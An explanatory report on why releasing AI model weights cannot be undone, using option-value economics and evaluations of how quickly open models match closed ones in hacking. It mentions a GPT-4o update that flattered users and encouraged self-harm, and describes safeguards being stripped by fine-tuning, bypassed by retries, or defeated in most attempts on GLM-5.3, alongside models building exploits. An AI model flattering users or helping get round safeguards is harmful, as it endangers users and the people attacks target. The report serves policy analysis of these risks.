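# The irreversibility of releasing AI model weights, and the order in which safety measures must come

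## What can no longer be undone once weights are public?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model turns the text it receives into the text it returns. Anyone who has them can run the model and change it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its download page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs about as much as copying any other very large file.

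A developer can let people use a model without handing over its weights. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models are hosted, meaning the weights stay on machines the provider controls and users send requests over a network. There are many steps between a secret model and a fully public one, such as a chat app, an interface for programmers, or a service that lets customers adapt the model without seeing its weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the important break at the point where the weights become downloadable. Until then, the provider can change the filters, cut off a user or shut the service down, but it can do none of this for copies people have downloaded.

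People often call such models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders could not rebuild the model from scratch. These omissions hardly matter for control, because the weights are enough to run and repurpose a model.

The usual way to repurpose a model is to fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data. A clinic might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, or a language community might teach it a language the developer neglected. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than the original training. It can also weaken a model's safeguards, which are any measures intended to stop harmful use. Some safeguards are built into the model by training it to refuse certain requests,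 such as those for help with a weapon. Others are outside the model, such as filters that check requests and answers, staff who look for patterns of abuse, and account bans.

### The controls a provider gives up

Most outside safeguards depend on the provider seeing what users do. If one account keeps asking about the same power-station software, a host can notice, slow the account down, investigate and close it. A downloaded copy runs on somebody else's computer, where the developer can't see how it is used. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developer loses the ability to trace misuse back to its source. This account carries some weight because the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with a developer, Z.ai, the Chinese company that publishes the open-weight GLM models.

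Filters also offer little protection once weights are public. A developer can package a filter with the weights, which is useful to an honest business. But the filter is a separate program, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that anyone holding the model can trivially switch it off.

The same paper compares patching a hosted model with patching a released one, using two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published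 a corrected file and asked people to switch, but it could not have made them. Every product already built on the faulty version would have kept the fault until its maker fixed it.

Withdrawing a model is the bluntest control a host has. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for every customer in the world (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If the weights had been public, Anthropic could not have turned off the copies that other people had downloaded.

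Hosting a model does not make it safe. Users get around refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can also override guardrails through hosted fine-tuning services. The host's advantage is that it can find out afterwards and respond.

Some protections remain after the weights are released. Refusal training is one, since it is part of the weights, but it is fragile. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. Often an attacker needs even less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran hacking tasks on the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The model occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable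 protection, because the model never acquires the skill and a user cannot restore it with a few examples. The user can still supply the missing material through further training or as text for the model to read.

A licence can come with the released weights, but it only states terms of use and doesn't enforce them. Meta's licence explicitly prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but according to Özcan and colleagues, people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

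The owner of a hosted model can publish its weights later, but no one can return a published model to hosted-only access. Moonshot, for example, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model in October and published the weights twelve days later.

### Copies, use and harm

"Irreversible" can describe the existence of copies, people's practical ability to run them, or the damage people can do with them. It applies to some of these much more than to others.

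Irreversibility applies most clearly to copies of the weights. Hugging Face or GitHub can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers. Anyone more determined can look for a copy that somebody stored or uploaded elsewhere. No central list of copies exists, so even if every copy were deleted, the developer could not know it.

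Running a copy is harder than obtaining one, at least for the largest models. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report for the Chinese news site IT之家, stresses the difference between "downloadable" and "runnable at home". At full precision, the Kimi K3.1 Pro file takes up about 5.6 terabytes. Rounding each number to four bits reduces it to about 1.4 terabytes, still far too large for a single machine with consumer graphics cards. For the previous version, Kimi K3, the chipmaker AMD validated a set-up with eight of its data-centre processors, which is roughly the minimum for trying the model out. For serving many users, Moonshot recommends 64 or more, according to the cloud company Northflank.

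The cost of such equipment is easier to state for somewhat older models. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B requires at least $200,000 worth of processors and DeepSeek v3 about $256,000, not counting servers, electricity and staff. Someone can therefore have a copy of a frontier-sized model on a hard drive and be unable to run it.

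It is less clear how reassuring this is, because people can also rent the machines by the hour or pay a company that already runs the model. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated network attack cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and roughly $85 with the closed Claude models used for comparison. Smaller models don't need a data centre, and Solaiman and colleagues mention a reduced version of DeepSeek's R1 that runs on a personal computer. The hard part of misuse also needs doing only once, because a well-equipped team can strip out a model's refusals and upload the result for others to use. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

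Users who rent hardware to run a model depend on a provider that a government can regulate. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban on a dangerous model would bind both the download platforms and the big cloud companies, and that the real gap is facilities and customers outside US jurisdiction. This seems right for ordinary businesses, but the argument is much weaker for foreign states or criminal groups with their own machines, which were the users least constrained by the cost of hardware. A government can therefore partly reverse practical use of a released model, but most easily among the users who cause the least concern.

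The harm a copy can do may also change after release, depending on society's defenses. A model that is good at finding software flaws is less useful to an attacker when defenders have used similar models to find and close them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that reportedly helped to foil an attempt to exploit a software flaw in 2025. Similarly, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, which makes a model's biological advice harder to act on. Tse and colleagues include such defenses in their framework, so whether a capability is acceptable can depend on how well prepared a society is.

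The risk from a model can also grow after its release, as people combine it with other tools, embed it in agents that act on their own, and find uses its developer never tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence so far on how well most protective measures work against AI-assisted harm. Later defences also cannot undo harm that has already happened. For example, closing a security flaw does not return data already stolen through it.

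### What hosted access leaves behind

Hosting a model instead of releasing its weights is only partly reversible. A provider can end access, but it cannot take back answers the model has already given. Customers who saved those answers can use them to train a smaller model to imitate the larger one, a technique called distillation. Distillation from answers gives the imitator less than the weights would, but closing the customer's account does not remove what the new model has already learned.

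Discoveries made with a model also persist. By 2026 the most advanced closed models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were getting good at both finding software weaknesses and writing code to exploit them, as WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes. Working attack code obtained from a hosted model remains usable after the provider bans the attacker, until someone fixes the weakness.

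Theft would also turn a hosted model into something like an open-weight one, without anyone having decided to release it. No theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. The host of a "closed" model therefore keeps control over future supply only as long as its security holds, though that is still much more control than a publisher of weights keeps.

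### What openness gives in return

Publishing weights has benefits as well as risks, which is why the order of steps needs careful thought. Outsiders can examine the model and check whether it behaves as its developer says. Some safety research is impossible without the weights, particularly interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it works. AISI, which warns plainly about the risks, says that some of its own research needs this access. Casper and colleagues mention the independent safety research that followed the release of DeepSeek's R1, a model then close to the frontier.

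Privacy is a more everyday benefit, since a hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its files to anyone. Open weights also let more organizations build with advanced models. An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and startups will never have the money to train a frontier model from scratch, and that many cannot afford to depend entirely on expensive proprietary ones. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found in its 2024 report that open models move control of the market away from a few large developers. The economic value of these benefits is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models and had to infer it from research on open science and open-source software.

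Irreversibility is also an often overlooked benefit of open weights. AISI lists it among their attractions, since a provider cannot change or discontinue them. In June 2026, the lack of that protection affected customers who had built their work on Claude Fable 5. Security agencies worry that no one can switch an open model off, but for a small company or a foreign ministry, that is a reason to choose it.

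The burden of delay therefore falls mostly on people nobody wants to stop. They wait, make do with a weaker model, or get one from elsewhere. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most capable open-weight models are already Chinese, and AISI estimated that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the closed ones in hacking skill.

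Some developers already act as if the order of steps matters. According to the framework it co-wrote, Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights last. It could still have stopped at any stage before publication. Any safety work that nobody can do after the weights are public has to be done during those earlier stages.

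## Why does irreversibility argue for waiting, and when does it not?

A developer with a finished model can publish its weights now or decide later. The usual rule of cost-benefit analysis is to publish if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. In the 1970s, economists studying land use showed that this rule can be wrong when a decision can't be reversed.

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) studies the choice between preserving a natural area and permanently developing it. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) gives the simplest version of their argument. In each of two periods, someone decides whether to preserve a tract of land or permanently develop it. In the first period, they don't know how much people will value the untouched land later, but they find out by the second.

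Developing now settles both periods at once. Preserving now leaves a second choice, which the owner will make with better information. The owner should therefore value the second period at the average of the best choices, one for each way the future might turn out. Analysts often did something simpler: they averaged the possible futures first and then picked the best choice for that average. If E means an average over possible futures and B the benefits in the second period, the two methods differ by

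E[max{B(preserve), B(develop)}] − max{E[B(preserve)], E[B(develop)]}

This difference is never negative, and it is positive whenever the new information could change the decision. Arrow and Fisher named it quasi-option value, though many economists now call it option value. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, used the averages anyway.

Henry (1974) reached the same result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

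The OECD explains that irreversibility argues for waiting only when there is also uncertainty and a chance to learn more. A developer who will learn nothing new by next year gains nothing by waiting until then, and new information does not help a developer who has already published the weights.

Economists who study business investment arrived at a similar rule. According to Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of putting it off exceeds the expected value of what the firm would learn by waiting. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this work further in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. One of their examples, as Fisher retells it, is a firm that can build a factory now or first see whether the price of its product goes up or down. Building now might be profitable on average,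 but a firm that waits can choose to build only if the price goes up. Dixit and Pindyck compared this to holding a call option, the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Building now, like using the option early, gives up the chance to see what happens first.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a one-in-ten chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it also does harm worth 75 in each period that people have it. Releasing it permanently now brings 20 in benefits and an expected 15 in harm (0.1 × 75 × 2). The benefits exceed the expected harm by 5, so the release passes the ordinary cost-benefit test.

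Now suppose the developer can withhold the weights for one period and run a perfect test. The developer loses the first period's benefits, but in the second period releases the model only if it is safe. This has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 4 more than releasing immediately.

If the developer could recall the weights, releasing now would be better than waiting. The first period would be worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5. By the second period the developer would know whether the model was dangerous and would recall it if so, which adds the same 9 as before, for a total of 11.5. The danger and the benefits are the same in both cases, so waiting is better in the first case only because recall is impossible.

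Fisher argues that Arrow and Fisher's option value is the same quantity as Dixit and Pindyck's, but the two differ in this example. Arrow and Fisher's is the value of the information to someone who has already decided to wait. A developer who waited without learning anything would release in the second period for an expected 2.5, while waiting with the test is worth 9, so the information is worth 6.5. Dixit and Pindyck's is the value of being free to postpone, which is the relevant number for deciding whether to wait. It is only 4, because the developer could have had 5 by releasing at once. Fisher's proof cancels some terms that only cancel when waiting is the better choice even without new information.

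The result depends on the chance of danger. If it is below about 7 percent, waiting for even a perfect test is not worth losing a period of benefits. If it is above about 13 percent, immediate release does more harm than good on average, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to reject it. Irreversibility changes the decision only when the chance is between those two figures, a narrower range than people on either side of the debate tend to assume.

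A few weeks of testing are much easier to justify than a year, because a shorter delay uses up less of the time in which the model is useful. With two equal periods, waiting uses up half of that time. If the first period were a tenth as long, with a tenth of the benefits and harm, releasing at once would be worth 2.75 and waiting would still be worth 9.

### When the test is imperfect and rivals exist

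Real tests miss things, and other developers may release something similar. Let *d* be the probability that the test catches a dangerous model, and *s* the probability that a rival releases an equivalent in the second period. A dangerous model then stays out of public hands only if the test catches it and no rival releases one like it. The probability of both is *d*(1 − *s*). Otherwise the public gets 10 in benefits and 75 in harm, a net loss of 65, and there is a one-in-ten chance of being in this situation at all. Waiting is therefore worth

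9 − 6.5 × [1 − *d*(1 − *s*)]

This is more than 5 only if *d*(1 − *s*) exceeds about 0.385. The table gives the value of waiting for several combinations.

| | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.25 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 1 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| *d* = 0.75 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| *d* = 0.5 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

Waiting is worthwhile only if the test is good and the capability stays scarce. The value of waiting depends on the product of these two factors, so strength in one cannot fully make up for failure in the other. If a rival is certain to publish an equally dangerous model next period, even a perfect test result no longer matters, because the capability will be available anyway. If nobody else is close but the test can't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, the developer gives up a period of benefits and learns nothing about whether release is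 safe.

The threshold follows from Bernanke's rule. Delaying release gives up the first period's expected net benefit of 2.5, while the information gained is worth 6.5 × *d*(1 − *s*). The two are equal when *d*(1 − *s*) is 2.5/6.5, or about 0.385.

In practice *d* and *s* are likely to rise together, because a longer wait gives both testers and rivals more time. The lag of four to seven months that AISI estimated for hacking skill suggests that *s* can rise fast. A developer should stop waiting when the growing chance of a substitute outweighs further improvement in the test. The developer may also have some influence over *s*. Since *s* matters only when the developer's own model has failed its test, the developer will have a finding to share with rivals, which might persuade some of them to hold back as well.

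The formula also leaves out false alarms. If an otherwise perfect test flagged one in five safe models as dangerous, and no rival released a model in place of the withheld one, waiting would be worth 7.2 instead of 9.

A developer might also wait without keeping a choice open. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, cites earlier work by Adner and Levinthal, in which a series of decisions counts as an option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a limit on losses and a real decision still to make. A company that has promised investors a release date, and will keep to it whatever the testers find, gives up the benefits of an earlier release without gaining an option.

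### Control is easiest when least is known

The argument so far assumes that information arrives on time. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, doubted that it usually does. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argued that people can control a technology early on, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive.

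Collingridge's example was the car. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that in 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the later problems with air pollution or leaded petrol. Decades later the problems were obvious, but by then so many other things depended on cars that change was hard.

With cars, control slipped away gradually while knowledge grew. But a developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of the copies as soon as people download them, and learns nothing extra that day to make up for it. Some of what the developer needs to know may be especially hard to find out early. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how the dilemma has worked out in practice, includes "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest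 risks to manage, a description that fits general-purpose AI models fairly well.

Collingridge thought better forecasting was a hopeless remedy. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake and remove its harmful effects quickly and cheaply. Open release might make mistakes easier to discover, because so many people can examine the model, but it makes them hard to correct. Hosted release is closer to what he recommended.

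Croy raises a serious objection to this advice. Keeping decisions easy to correct takes money and time, and nobody can say how much to spend without a rough estimate of how likely and how bad the mistakes will be. If forecasting is hopeless, nobody can make that estimate. The worked example has the same weakness, because someone who can't say whether the chance of danger is 2 percent or 10 percent doesn't know whether to wait.

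Croy's own answer is that ignorance comes in degrees. People could predict the consequences of the electric car in 1990 far more easily than those of the car in 1908, because they had lived with cars for most of a century. A model slightly better than ones the public already has is more like the electric car. The argument for waiting is much stronger for a model that can do something dangerous that no public model has done.

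### Adopting a technology that may do permanent damage

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extend the problem from one decision to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might cause a disaster that damages every sector using it, and only some of those sectors can switch back. For example, they suggest that secondary schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models were harming students' learning.

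A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is, how soon it would come, how likely the sector is to be unable to switch back, and how much damage it would then suffer. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one. It is therefore best to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add the others as confidence grows, slowly at first and then faster.

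Acemoglu and Lensman give a numerical example that starts with a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back to the old one, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster lower the chance that one is coming to about 8 percent, and 40 years lower it to about 3 percent. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

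In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-improving technology should, counterintuitively, spread more slowly. This is partly because they assume damage grows with capability, so the threat also grows faster. In addition, when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses only a small part of them. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be small compared with output, which should adopt a faster-improving technology sooner.

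The direction of these results is more useful than the number of years. The 20 percent is simply double the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and the authors stress how uncertain all the numbers are. And no developer can wait 40 years when others are months behind. Their framework also describes using a technology, which is different from publishing it. After a release, schools and hospitals can still decide not to use the model. But the developer can no longer offer it to the safest sectors first, and a government that wants the most dangerous uses to come last has to police the users.

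Acemoglu and Lensman also explain why developers might not wait even when they should. A private firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt too early. Suppose the company in the worked example received all the benefits of its model but bore only a fifth of the harm. Releasing at once would be worth 17 to the company and waiting only 9, although society would do better by waiting. A company that gives away its weights doesn't receive all the benefits, so the conflict of interest is smaller than in this example, but it still exists.

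### Learning by using

Arrow and Fisher's original model assumes that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value*. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors adopt the technology, though they acknowledge that early use might teach more.

The economist Joshua Gans argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) that if people learn about harms mainly by using AI in the real world, faster adoption is generally better, because the harms show up sooner and people can respond. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary from Economic Policy, the journal that published the paper, describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head".

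The worked example partly supports Gans's argument. Suppose only public use can reveal whether a model is dangerous. Waiting then teaches the developer nothing and is worth 2.5, so releasing now, at 5, is better. But what the developer learns from the release adds nothing to that 5, because it can't act on the discovery. If it could recall the model, the same discovery would raise the value of releasing now to 11.5. Gans recognises this, and says that the case for faster adoption is stronger when adoption is reversible. His 2024 article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, proposes small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage. His argument is a good reason not to withhold a model entirely, but only a weak reason to publish its weights as the first step.

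A developer that hosts its model can learn much of what it would learn by releasing the weights, and can still withdraw the model. OpenAI learned this way that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users, and could still undo the update. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* describes a company's pilot project similarly. The company spends a limited amount to learn how the technology works in its own organisation and leaves the larger decision for later. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, and after a trial decide whether the developer should release the system or withdraw it.

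A hosted trial mostly shows what people do while the provider's safeguards are in place, but people who download a model can remove those safeguards. Some uses also appear only once many people can modify the model freely. To learn about those uses before release, a developer has to rely on deliberate testing or on experience with weaker open models.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, analyse learning by using a technology together with learning by waiting. Wider use teaches people about the technology but risks irreversible harm, while waiting is safer but postpones the benefits. They propose limiting how much a firm can expand the technology in each period, with the regulator adjusting the limit as evidence comes in. They prove that this gives the best worst-case guarantee, even if the regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or how little it cares about harm to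 others. The proof relies on the firm being more willing to take risks than society, so if the firm wants to expand more slowly than the limit allows, society should want that too.

A limit on how quickly access expands suits a hosted service, which a provider can open to a hundred customers and then to a million. Such a limit is hard to apply to published weights, because a developer can't release them to a few people at a time and be sure no one else gets them.

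Koh and Sanguanmoo think that, in retrospect, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The point about learning is strong, but the lack of significant harm is weaker evidence than it looks, because a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of disaster turns out well nine times out of ten.

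They also mention that waiting gives defenders time to prepare, a benefit separate from learning. In the worked example, if one period's delay let defenders reduce the harm from 75 to below 50, waiting would be better than immediate release, even without a test and even if a rival was certain to release. The delay only helps in this way if defenders would not have made the same progress after a release.

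### When learning favours less caution

Expecting to learn more later doesn't always justify more caution now. This first came up in climate economics. Larry Epstein had shown in 1980 that the results of Arrow, Fisher and Henry, which favored more caution, were special cases, and had given conditions under which the opposite holds. Many economists still took those results to mean that governments should cut greenhouse gases harder today because better information about the damage was on its way. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph found that even the simplest model of global warming met neither the conditions for more caution nor those for less. When they added learning to a more realistic climate model, they found that for most parameter values governments should cut emissions *less* today if they expect to learn more. One explanation is that a government expecting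 better information can plan to cut hard later if the news is bad, so it has less need to cut now as a precaution.

Attitudes to risk can also affect whether irreversibility argues for waiting. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that for small risks, expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's wish to save against an uncertain future is strong enough compared with their dislike of risk itself.

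Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the original result, arguing that the exceptions are rather special and probably unimportant in practice. They also note that the dispute is about choices of degree, such as how much to emit or how large a factory to build. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result stands for all-or-nothing choices. Publishing a particular set of weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so Epstein's objection has little force there. It is a better objection to the general claim that uncertainty about AI is a reason to slow everything down.

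### What withholding can make permanent

A different objection does apply to publishing weights. Arrow and Fisher's landowner loses nothing permanent by waiting, because preserved land can still be built on next year. In environmental policy, both waiting and acting often have permanent consequences, as Pindyck (1998) describes in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. Pollution may do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. But a power company that installs smoke-cleaning equipment can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait before requiring the equipment. In Pindyck's basic case, where none of the policy's cost can be recovered, more uncertainty about future damage means a government should wait for stronger evidence before acting.

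*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) studies the same tension between polluting too much and spending too much on pollution control. Pindyck reports an earlier result of Kolstad's that uncertainty can raise or lower today's emissions once some of a policy's cost is unrecoverable. Irreversibility alone is then not enough to decide which side to favor, and someone has to estimate the permanent losses on each.

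Withholding model weights may also do permanent harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a study that compares release policies, lists several possibilities. A few companies that control access to the best models might gain lasting political influence. Attackers might break into a provider that holds everyone's data. Many services might fail together because they all depend on the same host. Commey first assumes that open release does permanent harm and controlled access does none, but varying this assumption can change the ranking of the policies. Commey chose the values for these harms, since nobody has measured the permanent harm from withholding.

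Dependence is probably the most familiar of these drawbacks. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) treats a change in society as practically irreversible if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it, and notes that technologies can cause such changes when people's lives come to depend on them. This can happen even with a hosted model, which its provider can always switch off, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Once enough hospitals and public offices have built their work around the model, switching it off becomes very disruptive. The longer a hosted trial lasts, therefore, the harder it is to use the option of ending it.

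Lost research is harder to classify. Many studies that need the weights can still take place a year later, and the delay is then an ordinary loss, like losing the first period's benefits in the worked example. But if outside researchers would have found a flaw in time for developers to avoid it in the next generation of models, releasing the weights later doesn't restore that chance.

The calculation already includes the benefits lost during the first period, so only losses that last beyond the delay need to be added. In the worked example, with a perfect test and no rival, immediate release would be the better choice only if those lasting losses were greater than 4. If the test catches three in four dangerous models and there is a one-in-four chance that a rival releases an equivalent model, a lasting loss of about 1.2 would be enough.

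## How soon does a withheld capability appear elsewhere?

In the worked example, waiting lost much of its value when a rival was likely to release an equally dangerous model. That likelihood depends on the capability lag, the time from when a capability first appears in a hosted model to when it appears in one that anyone can download.

In July 2026, AISI measured this lag for hacking. It gave open and closed models the same 70 short tasks, in areas such as finding software flaws, taking compiled programs apart and cryptography. The 18 easiest suited people with a technical background but little security experience, while the 8 hardest were at the level of someone with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best hacking models from February,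 four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack on a simulated company network. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short even of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or can't sustain a long task. Nobody was defending the networks, so the results are little help in predicting how models would do against a well-protected company.

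AISI's figure of four to seven months comes from these results. It had measured six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. A full-length network attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a little over half as much as with the Claude models. On short tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents and Opus 4.5 $12.50, about 45 times as much. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

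AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But it measured the lag at each open model's release, when the lag is shortest. On the short tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind at its release, and the lag had grown to almost seven months by the day before GLM-5.2 came out.

AISI also warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking skill that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Within weeks, Z.ai announced a model that came close to repeating it.

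### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to do something the software's maker never intended, such as reading a user's files. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published the weights after a two-week delay for safety work.

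Anthropic published its analysis of the new model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, on September 29. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, has strong capabilities for building complete exploits. Blanco (2026) gives the detailed figures in *GLM-5.3*, an article for the Argentine web host Donweb. One test used known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs embedded in web pages. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (about 14 percent), a difference so small that it could easily be chance.

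Another test used 100 tasks picked at random from an internal Anthropic benchmark. GLM-5.3 gained full control over what the target program did next in 4 percent of attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 6 percent. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Z.ai's models therefore went from no successes to two-thirds of Mythos Preview's rate in about two months.

Anthropic also had a security expert work with GLM-5.3 for a day, though the expert spent less than an hour on it in total. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maker. This finding is more convincing than the benchmark results because GLM-5.3 can't have memorised a solution nobody had published.

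Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in making open-weight rivals look dangerous, but government testers also found a large jump. In an assessment published on September 17, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and, according to Blanco, put it about four months behind the American frontier. Japan's AI safety institute found that the model's skill at developing attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

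Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 came close to matching its ability to build exploits. GLM-5.3's safeguards were also weaker. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, depending on the technique, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

By then the closed models had improved. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Z.ai's own scores put GLM-5.3 level with the newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them, with 54.4 percent against 78.0. Other open models had not caught up with Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released only a month before GLM-5.3, failed to gain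 the ability to run arbitrary code in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models succeeded in an average of 20. One leading open model can therefore lack a dangerous capability that the next one has.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

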